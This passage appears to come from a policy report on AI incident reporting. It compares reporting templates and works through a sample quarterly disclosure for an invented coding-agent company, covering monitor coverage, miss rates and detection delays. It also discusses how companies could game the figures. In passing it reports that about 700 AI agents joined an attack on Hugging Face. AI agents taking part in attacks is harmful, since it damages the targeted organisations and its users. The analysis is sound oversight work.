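| Time to contain | Authority, roughly | Authority, roughly | Nobody | Authority, roughly |
| Time to notify | Authority, for reports to itself | Nobody | Nobody | Authority, as deadlines only |
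| Triggers | Company, for slow detection | Nobody | Nobody | Authority; possibly the public, in summary |
| Powers to withdraw | Nobody | Authority, if the company used them | Authority, if the company used them and the report mentions it | Authority, as the executive who manages incident response |
| Last drill | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Incidents in the period | Authority, by counting reports | Authority, including near misses | Authority, and the public if the OECD posts them | Authority, for serious incidents |

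None of the four covers the date or result of a drill, or when the developer told the people or organisations affected. The timing of that notice was the main complaint in the Medicare case. The forms give only a rough time to contain an incident because they record when the incident ended or when the system returned to normal, and a developer might stop the damage in an hour but take a week to restore the service.

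Sidhu and colleagues' template is the only one that records when someone detected the incident. METR's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's role, but METR's list of what to report doesn't include that date or time. An authority would therefore struggle to tell from the report alone whether the developer had met the deadline.

The proposals also don't specify when one country should alert another about an AI incident. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for this and proposed a common set in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

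### A sample quarterly disclosure

A developer could fit all nine items on one page. The figures below are for an invented company that sells a coding agent:

| Item | July to September |
|---|---|
| Detection coverage | Monitors check 95% of customer traffic and 70% of internal agents' activity |
| Error rates | Monitors missed 8% of planted test cases; 60% of the alerts that reached staff were false |
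| Time to detect | Median 3 hours, longest 40 days |
| Time to contain, after detection | Median 1 hour, longest 6 hours |
| Time to notify those affected, after detection | Median 1 day, longest 3 days |
| Triggers | The company withdraws the agent after two confirmed break-ins; this did not happen |
| Powers to withdraw | The security lead on duty, within four hours |
| Last drill | 13 September, unannounced: 40 minutes for the app, nine hours for a partner's cloud |
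| Incidents | 5, plus 120 near misses |

A reader can learn a lot from this page. The drill shows that the company would have missed its own four-hour limit on the partner's cloud, and the coverage figures show that it monitors its own agents less thoroughly than its customers. The times come from these five incidents:

| Incident | Time to detect | Time from detection to containment | Time from detection to notification |
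|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| B | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 day |
| C | 3 hours | 30 minutes | 1 day |
| D | 8 hours | 6 hours | 2 days |
| E | 40 days | 1 hour | 3 days |

The median is the middle value when the times are in order, so the median time to detect is 3 hours. It would still be 3 hours if incident E had taken 9 hours or 400 days to detect. A company that published only the median would seem to detect incidents quickly, even though an agent had been doing damage for almost six weeks.

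Four of the five incidents took 8 hours or less, and the other took 40 days. The mean, which Sidhu and colleagues' guidelines use, is about 8 days. It shows that something went badly wrong, but it isn't close to any of the five times. With so few incidents, the company could publish all five times.

The notification figures also understate the delay, because they count from when an incident was detected. The victims of incident E heard about it within three days of its discovery, but 43 days after it began.

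The most serious problem is that the page covers only incidents the company found. Criminologists call unrecorded crime the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI incidents. Suppose two more incidents had been going on unnoticed for 50 and 70 days when the quarter ended. Counting them would raise the median from 3 hours to 8 hours and the longest time to at least 70 days. With four unnoticed incidents, each more than 40 days old, the median would be 40 days.

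This happened to Anthropic on a small scale. Its longest known delay in detecting an intrusion rose from under four months to at least six when it found an intrusion that its first search had missed. The figure got worse because Anthropic had searched more thoroughly, so a company that never searched its old records would have had a better figure without being better at detecting intrusions.

Readers therefore need the coverage and error rates alongside the detection times, to get some idea of how much the company could have missed. The company also needs to correct its figures for earlier quarters when it finds old incidents.

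### Burden, comparability and gaming

Companies already face overlapping reporting requirements. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45, some of which duplicate one another, according to Wei and Heim. *FLARE-AI* reports that outside researchers, too, often fill in many forms with largely the same information to alert everyone who needs to know about one flaw.

One way to reduce the burden of reporting is a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that receives reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other incidents and passes each one to the right agency. Sidhu and colleagues would also let a company file a short first report and add the details later. The OECD made most of its questions optional for the same reason, but a report without a date or the system's name isn't much use. A quarterly page should be less of a burden than any of these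 forms for a company that already tracks its incidents.

Making figures comparable across companies is harder. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends standard reports with broad categories instead of free text, which would make comparison easier and protect privacy but lose detail. Until companies agree on definitions, a company's figures will be more useful for tracking it over time than for ranking it against others, provided its own definitions stay the same.

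Loose definitions also let companies improve their figures without improving their safety. If the invented company counted incident A as three separate incidents of 30 minutes each, its median time to detect would fall from 3 hours to 1 hour. Car makers have exploited vague rules in a similar way. When American regulators asked about possible defects, some car makers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled cars over a fault it had denied.

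Clearer reporting rules can help. Some American states used to exempt companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. But a company could still keep fewer records so that it has less to report. Sidhu and colleagues want logs that reveal any tampering, and the independent investigators Dixon and Frase propose could compare those logs with the published figures.

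Even honest and comparable reports may change little. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction. Dixon and Frase's form and the OECD's both include a field for the action the company took, though the OECD's field is optional. A company could list on a quarterly page what it changed after each incident, and readers could see in the next quarter whether the same failure happened again.
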